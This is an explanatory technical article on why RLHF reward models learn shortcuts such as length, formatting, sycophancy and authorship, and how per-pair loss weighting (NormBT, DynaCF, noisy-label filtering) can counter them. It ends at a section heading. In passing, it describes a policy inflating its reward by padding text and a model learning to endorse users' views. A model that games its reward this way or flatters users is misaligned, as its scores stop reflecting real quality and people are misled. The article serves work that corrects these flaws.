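# Down-weighting spurious preference pairs in reward-model training

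## Why do reward models learn shortcuts from preference pairs?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers people. Developers first collect human judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. They use these judgements to train a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number, the reward. They then train the assistant, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model replaces the human judges in this step because they cannot read every response that the training produces. Developers also use the reward model on its own to pick the best of several candidate answers.

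Human preferences often correlate with surface features of the text. For instance, better answers are often longer, so a reward model that scores little except length will match the judges' choices fairly often. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, call such features shortcuts. They take the term from image classification, where a classifier may recognise an object by its background or texture. Their examples for reward models are verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (endorsing whatever the user already believes).

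Some remedies keep every human judgement but give suspect ones less weight during training. DynaCF (June 2026) and patterning (September 2026) are recent examples. Whether such a remedy can work depends on how the reward model learns the shortcut.

### One pair and its loss

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. The correct response explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. A second response replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong. A third repeats the wrong version and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. An open reward model with 8 billion parameters gave the three responses rewards of 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, in that order.

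Suppose a rater picks the correct response over the long wrong one. The *margin* of the pair is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, here 4.48 − 4.66 = −0.18. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, converts a margin $m$ into the probability that the rater makes this choice:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

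A margin of −0.18 gives the rater's actual choice a probability of 0.455, slightly less than even odds. The *Bradley-Terry loss* is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin, which comes to 0.79 for this pair. The loss would be 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2, and about 0.02 at a margin of 4. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over the whole dataset.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so whatever the responses have in common cancels, and any difference between them can be used to widen the margin. The loss doesn't account for why the rater chose one response over the other, so on this pair a general penalty on length would lower the loss just as a better grasp of superposition would.

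### From a slight imbalance to a strong dependence

Length was the first shortcut that researchers measured. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer response is labelled "chosen" in three open datasets. The share was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people judged long answers to questions, and 59.6% in a set of StackExchange answers ranked by upvotes. It was 63.1% in RLCD, a synthetic dialogue set whose rejected responses were written by a model instructed to be unhelpful. These figures are early and cover only three datasets, but *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) still uses them for length.

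Singhal and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset, sampled eight responses to each prompt and correlated reward with length. The correlation was highest for WebGPT, the dataset with the mildest imbalance, at 0.72, compared with 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for StackExchange.

To see how this kind of amplification can happen, suppose a reward model can detect only which of two responses is longer, and is trained on the StackExchange pairs, where the longer response wins 59.6% of the time. Its average loss is lowest when it scores the longer response higher by log(0.596/0.404), or 0.39, in every pair. That gap correctly gives the longer response about a 60% chance of winning. But picking the best of several candidates uses only their ranking, so the model would always favor the longest one.

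Real reward models detect much more than length, and how much they rely on it depends on what else they learn from the pairs. Singhal and colleagues tracked the margin of each training pair over several epochs. Most margins stayed near zero, meaning the models hardly learned those pairs. When the margin was large and positive, the chosen response was usually the longer one. Large negative margins, where the model confidently scored the rejected response above the chosen one, came overwhelmingly from pairs whose rejected response was longer. They suspect that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs dominates the training.

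One experiment balanced the data by dropping pairs until the longer response won as often as it lost at every size of length difference. On WebGPT, the reward model's correlation with length fell to −0.13, but accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Some of that loss may come from having less data. On StackExchange, the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so the overall share of pairs won by the longer response cannot fully explain the correlation there.

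More recent work finds shortcuts other than length. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 subsets of a dataset, arranged so that each pair was present in 20 and absent from 5. For each pair, they took the average probability that models trained on it gave to the rater's choice, and subtracted the average for models trained without it. They call this difference counterfactual memorization. When it is high, the model gets the pair right only if it has seen it, usually because the pair is an exception to a general rule that the model has learned. They then used 84 automatically annotated text features, plus the datasets' own metadata, to predict which pairs would have high counterfactual memorization.

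In PRISM, a dataset of about 58,000 pairs with responses from 21 chat models, one of the strongest predictors was which model had written each response. The reward models scored some chat models' prose higher across the board, broadly in line with average human taste. When a generally less-liked model had written the better answer, the reward models tended to get the pair right if they had trained on it but often got it wrong otherwise. A second dataset, COMMUNITY, has about 137,000 pairs and draws all the responses in a turn from a single model, so the reward models could not use authorship to choose between them. There the artifact came from how raters were recruited. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and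 the others in English proficiency or topics discussed.

In both datasets, the models overgeneralized a preference for longer responses. They generalized readily to pairs where the chosen response was longer or more complex, but had to memorize the pairs that broke this pattern. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized region contained many brief chosen responses, some only one word long.

The strongest predictor was how strongly the rater preferred the chosen response. After training on clear-cut pairs, the models fitted them very well but improved little on similar unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues think the models waste capacity widening margins that are already safe, because doing so still lowers the loss a little. Part of the effect in PRISM may come from the training objective, which used the raters' strength of preference, but the effect also appears in COMMUNITY, where the objective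 did not use it.

Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these are associations, and the estimates are noisy because each pair has only five held-out runs. A reduced rerun with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Some chat models do write better answers more often than others, so authorship is partly a real signal of quality, which makes it a good shortcut.

Related evidence comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs with the same logistic loss and no separate reward model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that when a single pair of models generated all the responses, margins and accuracy on that data rose during training without a matching improvement in the policy. Its theoretical analysis predicts that spurious features emerge more readily when few models generate the pairs. If one model writes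 every winner and another every loser, any mannerism that distinguishes the two models predicts the label.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that training on more preference pairs does not eliminate shortcuts. They analyse DPO in a simplified setting where each response is a list of feature scores and the implicit reward is a weighted sum of them. In that setting the DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on feature differences, so the argument also applies to a linear reward model.

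Take the simplest case, with one feature $q$ for quality and one feature $s$ for the surface cue, say length. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. Write $\mu_q$ and $\mu_s$ for the average differences, $\Sigma_{qq}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ for the average squared differences, and $\Sigma_{qs}$ for the average product of the two. As long as margins stay small, the logistic curve is nearly straight, and one can solve for the weight on the cue at which training settles:

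$$w_s = 2\,\frac{\Sigma_{qq}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{qs}\,\mu_q}{\Sigma_{qq}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{qs}^2}$$

Two properties of the data can make this weight differ from zero.

- *Mean bias* ($\mu_s \neq 0$): chosen responses are longer on average, so length predicts the winner directly. This acts from the first training step. All margins are then close to zero, every pair pulls on the weights with the same force, and the update points along the average difference, cue included.
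- *Leakage* ($\Sigma_{qs} \neq 0$): differences in length go along with differences in quality, and training cannot cleanly divide the credit between them.

Moya and colleagues prove that if either condition holds, the weight on the cue is "generically" nonzero. It can still be zero because the leakage term carries a minus sign, so the two terms can cancel. Suppose $\Sigma_{qq}=\Sigma_{ss}=1$, $\Sigma_{qs}=0.5$ and $\mu_q=0.3$. If chosen responses are longer by $\mu_s=0.2$ on average, the cue gets a weight of 0.13. At $\mu_s=0.15$ the weight is exactly zero, and at $\mu_s=0$ it is −0.4, which penalizes length. The winners would be longer by the break-even value of 0.15 just because they are better. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve on quality alone, $\mu_s$ equals that value, and a linear model trained on their labels gives length no weight, however closely length tracks quality.

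A reward model learns to reward a cue such as length only when the cue predicts the winner better than its correlation with measured quality can explain. This happens when raters like length for its own sake. It also happens when the model's features capture only part of quality, because length then carries information about the part they miss. The second case is probably the more common one in real reward models, since a proof's length is much easier to detect than its correctness.

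The formula does not include the number of pairs. Moya and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall under new conditions into two terms. One is estimation error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size. The other comes from the change in how the cue relates to quality, and it stays the same even with infinite data. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, their plain-language account of the work, reports that a small neural network tested on pairs with the correlation reversed was about 25% accurate whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

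They also had a 1-billion-parameter language model choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size and building age had a 0.99 correlation with the right answer during training. Accuracy was 92% while the correlation held, 74% once they removed it and 64% once they reversed it. That correlation is far stronger than any between length and quality in ordinary preference data, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how large its effect usually is. The proof covers only linear models with small margins.

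A learned cue does harm only when its relation to quality changes. A reward model that favours long answers works well while longer answers are better, but a policy trained to maximise its scores can change that relation by padding its text. The argument about adding data applies to data *from the same source*. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Selective Tie Learning* that a remedy must alter either the training objective or the mix of training examples. Adding pairs of equally good responses and giving some existing pairs less weight both change the averages in the formula.

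### Three kinds of pair

Which pairs should count for less? Complaints about "noisy" preference data run together three situations, and the cat example can illustrate each of them.

If the rater picks the long answer about entanglement over the short correct one because it seems more thorough, the result is a *wrong label caused by a cue*. Agreement with the user can have the same effect as length. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace sycophancy to raters who favour responses that affirm the user's stance. They derive a measure of this bias that predicts when the learned reward will be higher for agreement than for correction.

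A *right label that the cue also predicts* occurs when the long answer is correct and the rater chooses it for that reason. The model can still fit the pair using length alone, without learning any physics.

A *random labelling error* occurs when a rater accidentally selects the response they didn't prefer. For example, a rater comparing two responses of equal length might mean to click on "superposition" but click on "entanglement" instead.

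The formula above shows that random label errors and errors caused by length have different effects. If raters flip a random 10% of all labels, the average differences $\mu_q$ and $\mu_s$ both shrink by a fifth, while the $\Sigma$ terms don't change. The weights on quality and length therefore also shrink by a fifth, which makes the model's predictions less confident but no more dependent on length. Wrong labels caused by length raise $\mu_s$ and lower $\mu_q$, which is the worst combination, while correct labels that favor longer answers raise both.

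The term *spurious pair* therefore covers pairs whose wrong label was caused by a cue, and pairs whose correct label the current model fits through the cue. It excludes random errors. Once a reward model scores by length, it easily fits the wrong labels that length caused, so their loss is low. Random errors have high loss, and so do *counter-shortcut pairs*, in which the better response lacks the cue, such as a short correct answer chosen over a long wrong one. The heavily memorized one-word answers in PRISM are counter-shortcut pairs. A developer who confuses spurious pairs with random errors and discards high-loss pairs as noise would therefore remove the examples that contradict the shortcut.

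Deleting a spurious pair loses a true judgement about quality only if the pair's label is right. This is a reason to reduce the weight of a suspect pair instead of removing it, particularly because the text of a pair often doesn't show whether its label is right.

### Benchmarks that separate style from substance

RewardBench, a benchmark that Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses to a prompt. According to Liu and colleagues, such benchmarks often save money by taking the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weaker model. A reward model can then do well by recognising the strong model's style. Verhoeven and colleagues cite RewardBench 2, a harder successor from 2025, as evidence that reward models depend on familiar data, because the models' scores fell markedly once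 the benchmark's makers filtered out prompts similar to those in common training sets.

RM-Bench addresses the problem of style directly by using the same model, GPT-4o, to write both the right and the wrong response for most of its roughly 1,300 prompts. For chat, Liu and colleagues got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and used known solutions and unit tests to select one right and one wrong answer. The safety prompts are either dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, or harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. An uncensored model wrote the harmful responses to the dangerous requests.

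Each response then appears in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type). GPT-4o removes the formatting to make a detailed plain version, and summarises that to make a concise one. In chat the correct responses average 423, 351 and 40 tokens (word pieces) respectively. Pairing every style of the right response with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons for each prompt:

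| | Wrong response: concise | Wrong response: detailed | Wrong response: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right response: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right response: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right response: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy are each the average of three cells. Style favours the right response in Easy pairs and the wrong one in Hard pairs, while both responses in a Normal pair have the same style. The errors are the same in all three splits, so a reward model that ignored length and formatting would score about equally on each.

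In 2024 Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and even a leading one scored only 46.6% when style worked against the right answer. In 2026 Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, on an unmodified, widely used public preference dataset. Averaged over five runs, it scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. The Hard score is worse than guessing, so the model usually ranked the wrong answer first when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted. The 45-point gap between Easy and Hard comes from length and formatting together, and the splits do not test for sycophancy or any other cue.

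## What does a weight on a pair do to the Bradley-Terry loss?

A *sample weight* is a number $w_i$ that multiplies the loss of pair $i$. With $N$ pairs and margins $m_i$, training minimises

$$L_w = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log\sigma(m_i)$$

If every weight is 1, the weighted loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A weight of 0 removes the pair, and a weight of 2 is equivalent to including it twice.

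Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each of the network's parameters. The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, so by the chain rule pair $i$ contributes this much to the gradient, apart from the constant $1/N$:

$$-\,w_i\,\bigl(1-\sigma(m_i)\bigr)\,\nabla m_i$$

Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient, so every pair pushes them in the direction $\nabla m_i$, which widens that pair's margin. The middle factor is the model's prediction error on the pair, which is one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice. The error is 0.545 for the Schrödinger's cat pair, with its margin of −0.18, and 0.018 for a pair that the model ranks correctly with a margin of 4. If both margins are equally easy to move, the cat pair pushes about 30 times as hard. A weight of 0.1 on the cat pair would reduce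 that to about 3 times.

The weight changes the size of a pair's gradient but not its direction. A spurious pair with a weight of 0.1 still moves the model towards the shortcut, and whether the model learns the shortcut depends on the sum of the gradients from all the other pairs.

Some methods compute the weight from the current model and have to treat it as a constant when taking the gradient. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower the loss by lowering the weights. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), for example, sets the weight to one minus a score for the model's sensitivity to surface changes, with a floor of 0.1. If the gradient flowed through that score, training could reduce the loss by making the model more sensitive to surface changes.

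### The weights already in the standard loss

The ordinary loss gives every pair a weight of 1, but the other two factors still make some pairs count for much more than others. Prediction error is meant to have this effect, since a model should learn most from the pairs it gets wrong. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) argues that the size of $\nabla m_i$ acts as a second, unintended weight.

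A reward model first turns the prompt and response into a long vector $h$, the representation, and its last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. For the parameters of that last layer, the length of the gradient is exactly

$$\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr)\,\lVert h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\rVert$$

so the pair's influence is proportional to the distance between the two representations. For the layers below, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound proportional to the same distance, on the assumption that the network varies smoothly. An upper bound forces close pairs to have weak gradients but only allows distant pairs to have strong ones, so they also measured the relationship. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew steadily with distance. The correlation between the distance and the full length of $\nabla m$ was 0.93 for a Gemma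 model with 2 billion parameters. For a Llama model with 3 billion it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later.

In close pairs, a detail often decides which response is better. One RewardBench pair, for example, consists of two short programs for finding the largest prime factor of a number, and a single-letter difference makes one of them wrong. By contrast, a refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request have almost nothing in common. Of RewardBench's four categories, Reasoning, which includes the programming pairs, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients.

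Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, is a dynamic weight that cancels the distance:

$$w = \frac{\mu}{\lVert h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\rVert+\epsilon}$$

$\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\mu$ is a running mean of the distance. After each batch, $\mu$ is updated to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. A pair at half the mean distance gets a weight of 2, and a pair at twice the mean distance gets 0.5. The network already computes both representations, so the weight adds almost no computation.

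They trained two base models on two preference datasets, Unified-Feedback and Skywork, with about 80,000 pairs each. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, in percent:

| Base model, training data | Average: standard loss | Average: NormBT | Reasoning: standard loss | Reasoning: NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
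| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

The improvement is concentrated in Reasoning, as the theory predicts. A rerun with five random seeds on half of the Unified-Feedback pairs gave an average gain of 1.5 points (±0.6) and a gain of 5.2 points (±2.1) on Reasoning, with little change in the other categories.

NormBT also did better at choosing among up to 402 candidate answers to each of 1,000 prompts, as judged by a larger reward model. The larger model had been trained on all of Unified-Feedback, the source of the smaller models' training pairs, so it may share some of their shortcuts.

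Cancelling the distance seems to reduce reliance on style only slightly. Two responses with very different length and formatting probably lie far apart, so the standard loss should give such pairs extra influence. Xie and colleagues compared one NormBT model with its standard counterpart on RM-Bench. Accuracy on Hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, rose from 29.5% to 32.5%, while accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 84.6% to 83.8%. The gap between the two splits shrank only from 55 points to 51, which suggests that representation distance explains little of the model's dependence on style. NormBT reduces the influence of any pair whose responses lie far apart, whether it is a refusal and a harmful answer or a long answer and a short one.

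NormBT also gives more weight to pairs whose responses are nearly the same, even when the rater had no real reason to prefer either. Xie and colleagues warn that this could amplify noise in a dataset with many such pairs. Their training data excluded pairs whose responses had identical ratings.

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces a related problem to variation in the lengths of the representations, which lets some rewards become abnormally large. The paper adds a penalty that keeps the rewards in each batch summing to zero. This limits extreme rewards without redistributing influence between pairs. In Xie and colleagues' comparison on Gemma 2B, the penalty left the RewardBench average unchanged at 72.2%. However, Hong and colleagues report gains of more than 5% on complex preference tasks with a model of 8 billion parameters.

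Other methods change the prediction-error factor. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model for role-playing dialogue, subtracts a number $M$ from the margin inside the logistic function, so the factor becomes $1-\sigma(m-M)$. It computes $M$ from how much better the model predicts the text of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. When $M$ is negative, the pair's gradient approaches zero at a lower margin, much as if the pair had a smaller weight. But a negative $M$ barely reduces the gradient on pairs that the model gets badly wrong. At a margin of −10, the factor is close to 1 with or without an $M$ of −4, whereas a weight of 0.1 would cut the gradient to a tenth at any margin.

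### Four groups of pairs

An illustration with invented numbers shows what explicit weights can do. Suppose that in every pair one response is better and one is longer, and that all differences in quality and length have the same size. The reward is linear, with coefficient $a$ on quality and $b$ on length, so each difference adds or subtracts its coefficient from the margin. The raters' choices fall into four groups:

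| The chosen response is | Share of pairs | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| better and longer | 60% | $a+b$ |
| better and shorter | 20% | $a-b$ |
| worse and longer | 15% | $-a+b$ |
| worse and shorter | 5% | $-a-b$ |

Better-and-longer pairs and worse-and-shorter pairs come from the same kind of comparison, one in which the better response is also the longer one. The raters picked the better response in 60 cases and the worse in 5. Better-and-longer pairs push $a+b$ up with a total force of $60\,(1-\sigma(a+b))$, and worse-and-shorter pairs push it down with $5\,\sigma(a+b)$. Training settles where the two forces are equal, which is where the predicted odds match the observed odds of 60 to 5. The same argument applies to the comparisons in which the better response is the shorter one, which gives two equations:

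$$a+b=\log\frac{60}{5}=2.48,\qquad a-b=\log\frac{20}{15}=0.29$$

The quality coefficient is half their sum, $a=1.39$, and the length coefficient is half their difference, $b=1.10$. The small-margin formula in the previous section would give 0.99 and 0.70, but it is inaccurate here because the margins aren't small. This model still ranks the better response first in all four groups, but a policy that adds 1.3 units of length gains more reward than one that improves quality by one unit.

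A weight on a group multiplies its count in these equations. There are at least three ways to bring the length coefficient to zero:

| Weighting | $a$ (quality) | $b$ (length) | Predicted chance that the better of two equally long responses wins | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 1.10 | 80% | 1.00 |
| 1/9 on worse-and-longer pairs | 2.48 | 0 | 92% | 0.87 |
| 1/9 on better-and-longer pairs | 0.29 | 0 | 57% | 0.47 |
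| 1/3 on all pairs with a longer chosen response | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 0.50 |

Weighting the worse-and-longer pairs by 1/9 leaves 1.67 of them against 20 better-and-shorter pairs, so $a-b$ rises to $\log 12$, the same as $a+b$. Weighting the better-and-longer pairs by 1/9 instead leaves 6.67 of them against 5 worse-and-shorter pairs, so $a+b$ falls to $\log(4/3)$, the same as $a-b$. Weighting both groups by 1/3 makes both odds 20 to 5, so $a+b$ and $a-b$ both equal $\log 4$.

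All three weightings remove length completely, so a benchmark that measured only reliance on length would score them the same, but they affect quality very differently. Down-weighting worse-and-longer pairs removes wrong labels, which makes quality appear to predict the raters' choices more reliably. Down-weighting better-and-longer pairs discards most of the evidence that raters care about quality, and the quality coefficient $a$ falls by four fifths. If quality and length were the only features, any positive $a$ would still rank the better response first, but a real reward model can use other cues. A formatting coefficient of 0.5, for example, would outweigh a quality coefficient of 0.29 but not one of 1.39.

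Down-weighting only the pairs whose chosen response is worse and longer is the most attractive option, but also the hardest to carry out. To find those pairs, a developer must already know which response is better, and could then simply correct the labels. Giving all longer-chosen pairs a weight of 1/3 requires only a word count. If the raters' choices follow a Bradley-Terry curve in which they value length for its own sake, this weight also recovers the correct quality coefficient, because 1/3 is $e^{-1.10}$ and exactly cancels the raters' preference for length.

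The size of the weight matters as much as the choice of pairs, because too small a weight reverses the length bias. With a weight $w$ on all longer-chosen pairs, the length coefficient is $1.10+\log w$. At $w=0.1$ it is −1.20, so the model penalises length about as strongly as it rewarded it before. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem on real data. For comparison with patterning, they reweighted the pairs by length difference alone, on the same scale as patterning's weights. The resulting model scored higher on RM-Bench's Hard pairs than on its Easy ones, which means it had become biased against long or heavily formatted answers. It also lost much more accuracy on RewardBench 2 than patterning did.

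Deleting a whole group is even worse. If a developer removed every better-and-longer pair, the only remaining comparisons between a better, longer response and a worse, shorter one would be the 5 that the raters got wrong. The equation for $a+b$ would have no finite solution, and training would keep pushing both coefficients further below zero, so the model would score worse responses higher. A minimum weight above zero prevents this.

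### When counter-shortcut pairs are missing

If the dataset has no better-and-shorter pairs, which are the counter-shortcut pairs in this illustration, weighting such pairs has no effect. As long as the worse-and-longer pairs keep some weight, every comparison between a short good answer and a long bad one favours the long one, and training pushes $a-b$ down without limit.

Giving the worse-and-longer pairs a weight of zero doesn't solve the problem either, because in all the remaining pairs the better response is the longer one. These pairs determine the sum $a+b$ but not how it divides between quality and length, so a model that scores only quality and a model that scores only length fit them equally well. Training will tend to produce a model that relies on whichever feature the network detects more easily, which is usually length. A developer has to add new pairs to separate the two features.

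If pairs that contradict the spurious cue exist but are rare, weighting can work in principle, but it depends on very few pairs. If 990 of 1,000 pairs agree with the cue and 10 contradict it, giving both groups equal influence requires a weight of 99 on each of the 10 and 1 on each of the others. By a standard measure of effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, the reweighted dataset is then about as informative as 40 equally weighted pairs. A single labelling error among the 10 would carry a twentieth of the total weight.

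The linear model has only two coefficients, so it has to compromise between groups that disagree, and the weights determine how much each group influences the fit. But a network with billions of parameters can eventually memorise nearly every pair. Its prediction errors are then close to zero, and the weights matter mainly for the order in which it learned the pairs. Both Xie and colleagues and Liu, Miao and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data, which gives the network less opportunity to memorise and probably leaves the weights more influence.

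### Weights taken from the loss itself

Real data has no labels for the four groups. The loss on each pair takes no extra computation, and two older lines of research use it in opposite ways.

Methods for training with noisy labels treat a high loss as a sign of a labelling error, because a network usually learns the general pattern before it memorises the exceptions. *TREND* (2025) applies this "small-loss principle" to preference pairs in reinforcement learning, with three reward networks that select low-loss pairs for one another. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trains two language-model reward models in a similar way. In each batch, each model picks the 70 to 80% of pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. At the start of each epoch, the method also sorts the pairs from easy to hard so that the two models progress at the same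 pace.

Training with paired models works well against random label errors. Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a human preference dataset and trained on it. Accuracy on RewardBench was 64.4% with standard training, 67.6% with a single model that filtered the data by its own loss, and 74.4% with the paired models. They attribute the gap between the single model and the paired models to confirmation bias, since a model that selects its own training data keeps the preference pairs that agree with its current mistakes.

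A shortcut is a mistake of that kind, and the four groups show when it becomes a problem. Suppose we keep the 80% of pairs on which a model has the lowest loss.

- If its coefficients are 1.39 for quality and 1.10 for length, the loss is 0.08 on better-and-longer pairs, 0.56 on better-and-shorter pairs and 0.85 or more on the rest. The model keeps exactly the pairs with correct labels.
- If it has picked up length first, with coefficients of 0.5 for quality and 1 for length, the loss is 0.47 on worse-and-longer pairs and 0.97 on better-and-shorter ones. It keeps all the wrong labels that favour length and discards three quarters of the counter-shortcut pairs.

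Selecting pairs with low loss strengthens whichever feature the model currently relies on more. Wang and colleagues' unmodified reward model got fewer than half of RM-Bench's Hard pairs right, so on pairs like those it relies more on the spurious feature.

A second model does not obviously help with shortcuts such as length. Two reward models trained on the same pairs make different random mistakes, so they can correct each other on flipped labels. But both learn that longer responses tend to win, so both will have low loss on the pairs that length explains. Zhang and colleagues tested their method with labels flipped at random and scored the models on RewardBench, where a model can score well by recognising a strong model's style. Their results are good evidence about random noise but provide little evidence about shortcuts.

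*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) provides some direct evidence against trusting low-loss pairs. When its reward model trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences, the loss quickly fell to zero and the model learned surface patterns. Softened labels, which set the target probability of the rater's choice below 1, kept the loss from reaching zero and improved performance considerably. With a target of 0.9, a pair's gradient falls to zero when its margin reaches 2.2, and above that it reduces the margin. Xie and colleagues applied the same softening to ordinary mixed data and found that it lowered Gemma 2B's RewardBench average from 72.3% to 70.0%. Softening may help when clear-cut pairs dominate the data and hurt when there are many subtle pairs, whose gradients are already weak.

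The opposite approach, which comes from image and text classification, treats a high loss as a sign that an example contradicts a shortcut. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a first model for a few epochs, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples that the first misclassified. On four tasks with known shortcuts, it closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and a method that requires a group label for every training example, for instance whether the shortcut holds for it. *Just Train Twice* needed group labels only for a small validation set. *Learning from Failure* (2020), a similar method for image classifiers, trains the deliberately biased model and the corrected one at the same time.

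Whether this approach works on the four groups depends on the first model. If the first model ranks by length alone, it misclassifies every pair whose chosen response is shorter. Tripling the weight of those pairs has the same effect as multiplying the weight of all the others by a third, so the second model gets coefficients of 1.39 for quality and 0 for length. But if the first model already ranks by quality, it misclassifies the 20% of pairs in which the raters chose the worse response. Tripling the weight of those pairs amplifies the labelling errors, reducing the quality coefficient from 1.39 to 0.29 while leaving the length coefficient at 1.10.

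This failure is more likely with preference data than with curated image datasets, because raters often disagree or make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 40% of the pairs in open preference datasets may have corrupted labels. Even a first model that relies entirely on length will misclassify some randomly mislabeled pairs along with the counter-shortcut pairs, and the second model will train harder on both.

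Counter-shortcut pairs and labelling errors can both have a high loss, so telling them apart requires other information, such as how the margin changes when someone rewrites the response, or how the pair affects performance on data with trusted labels.

### Weights that do not average to one

Multiplying all the weights by the same number keeps the groups' relative weights the same, so it doesn't change the solution in the four-group example. It does change the size of each training step. Giving all longer-chosen pairs a weight of 1/3 brings the average weight across all pairs to 0.5. If the weighted loss is still divided by the number of pairs, the initial gradient is correspondingly smaller, and the model learns more slowly under plain gradient descent, much as with a lower learning rate.

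In a fixed number of steps, a weighted model may therefore end up with smaller margins and less memorisation than an unweighted one, even if the weights identify no spurious pairs at all. A comparison between the two would mix the effect of choosing the right pairs with the effect of training more gently. One way to separate them is to divide the loss by the sum of the weights:

$$\tilde L_w = -\frac{\sum_i w_i\log\sigma(m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

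After this normalization, the weight of 1/3 becomes 0.67 and the weight of 1 on the shorter-chosen pairs becomes 2. Down-weighting some pairs always increases the relative weight of the rest.

Wang and colleagues use this normalized loss for patterning. When a weight is negative, they swap the pair's labels and use the weight's absolute value. The weights should average 1 in theory, but estimation error lowered the average to 0.966 in their main experiment. Liu, Miao and colleagues divide DynaCF's loss by the number of pairs in the batch. Since DynaCF's weights never exceed 1, its average update can shrink whenever the model is sensitive to surface changes.

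The effect of this shrinkage depends on the optimiser. The widely used Adam optimisers divide each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor almost cancels out, and only changes in the average weight over time have much effect. Liu, Miao and colleagues also cap the length of the gradient at 1.0. The cap removes the shrinkage when the gradient exceeds 1.0 both with and without weights, because both versions are cut to the same length, but the shrinkage remains when the gradient is below the cap. Training the unweighted baseline with its learning rate multiplied by the average weight could test whether the shrinkage matters.

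NormBT has the clearest measurement of what happens when the scale drifts. Xie and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent plus momentum, which does not correct for the size of the gradient. When they removed the running mean and weighted each pair by one over the distance between its representations, Gemma 2B's RewardBench average fell from 73.6% to 67.8%, below the 72.3% of the standard loss. The relative weights within a batch were the same in both versions, but the distances change considerably during training, so without the running mean the overall size of the updates changed too.

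Normalizing within each batch can undo the down-weighting when batches are small. If a batch contains only suspect pairs, all with a weight of 0.1, dividing by the sum of the weights restores them to full weight. Normalizing by a running mean of the weights over many batches, or by their sum over the whole dataset when they are fixed in advance, avoids this.

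## How does DynaCF turn sensitivity to surface changes into a weight?

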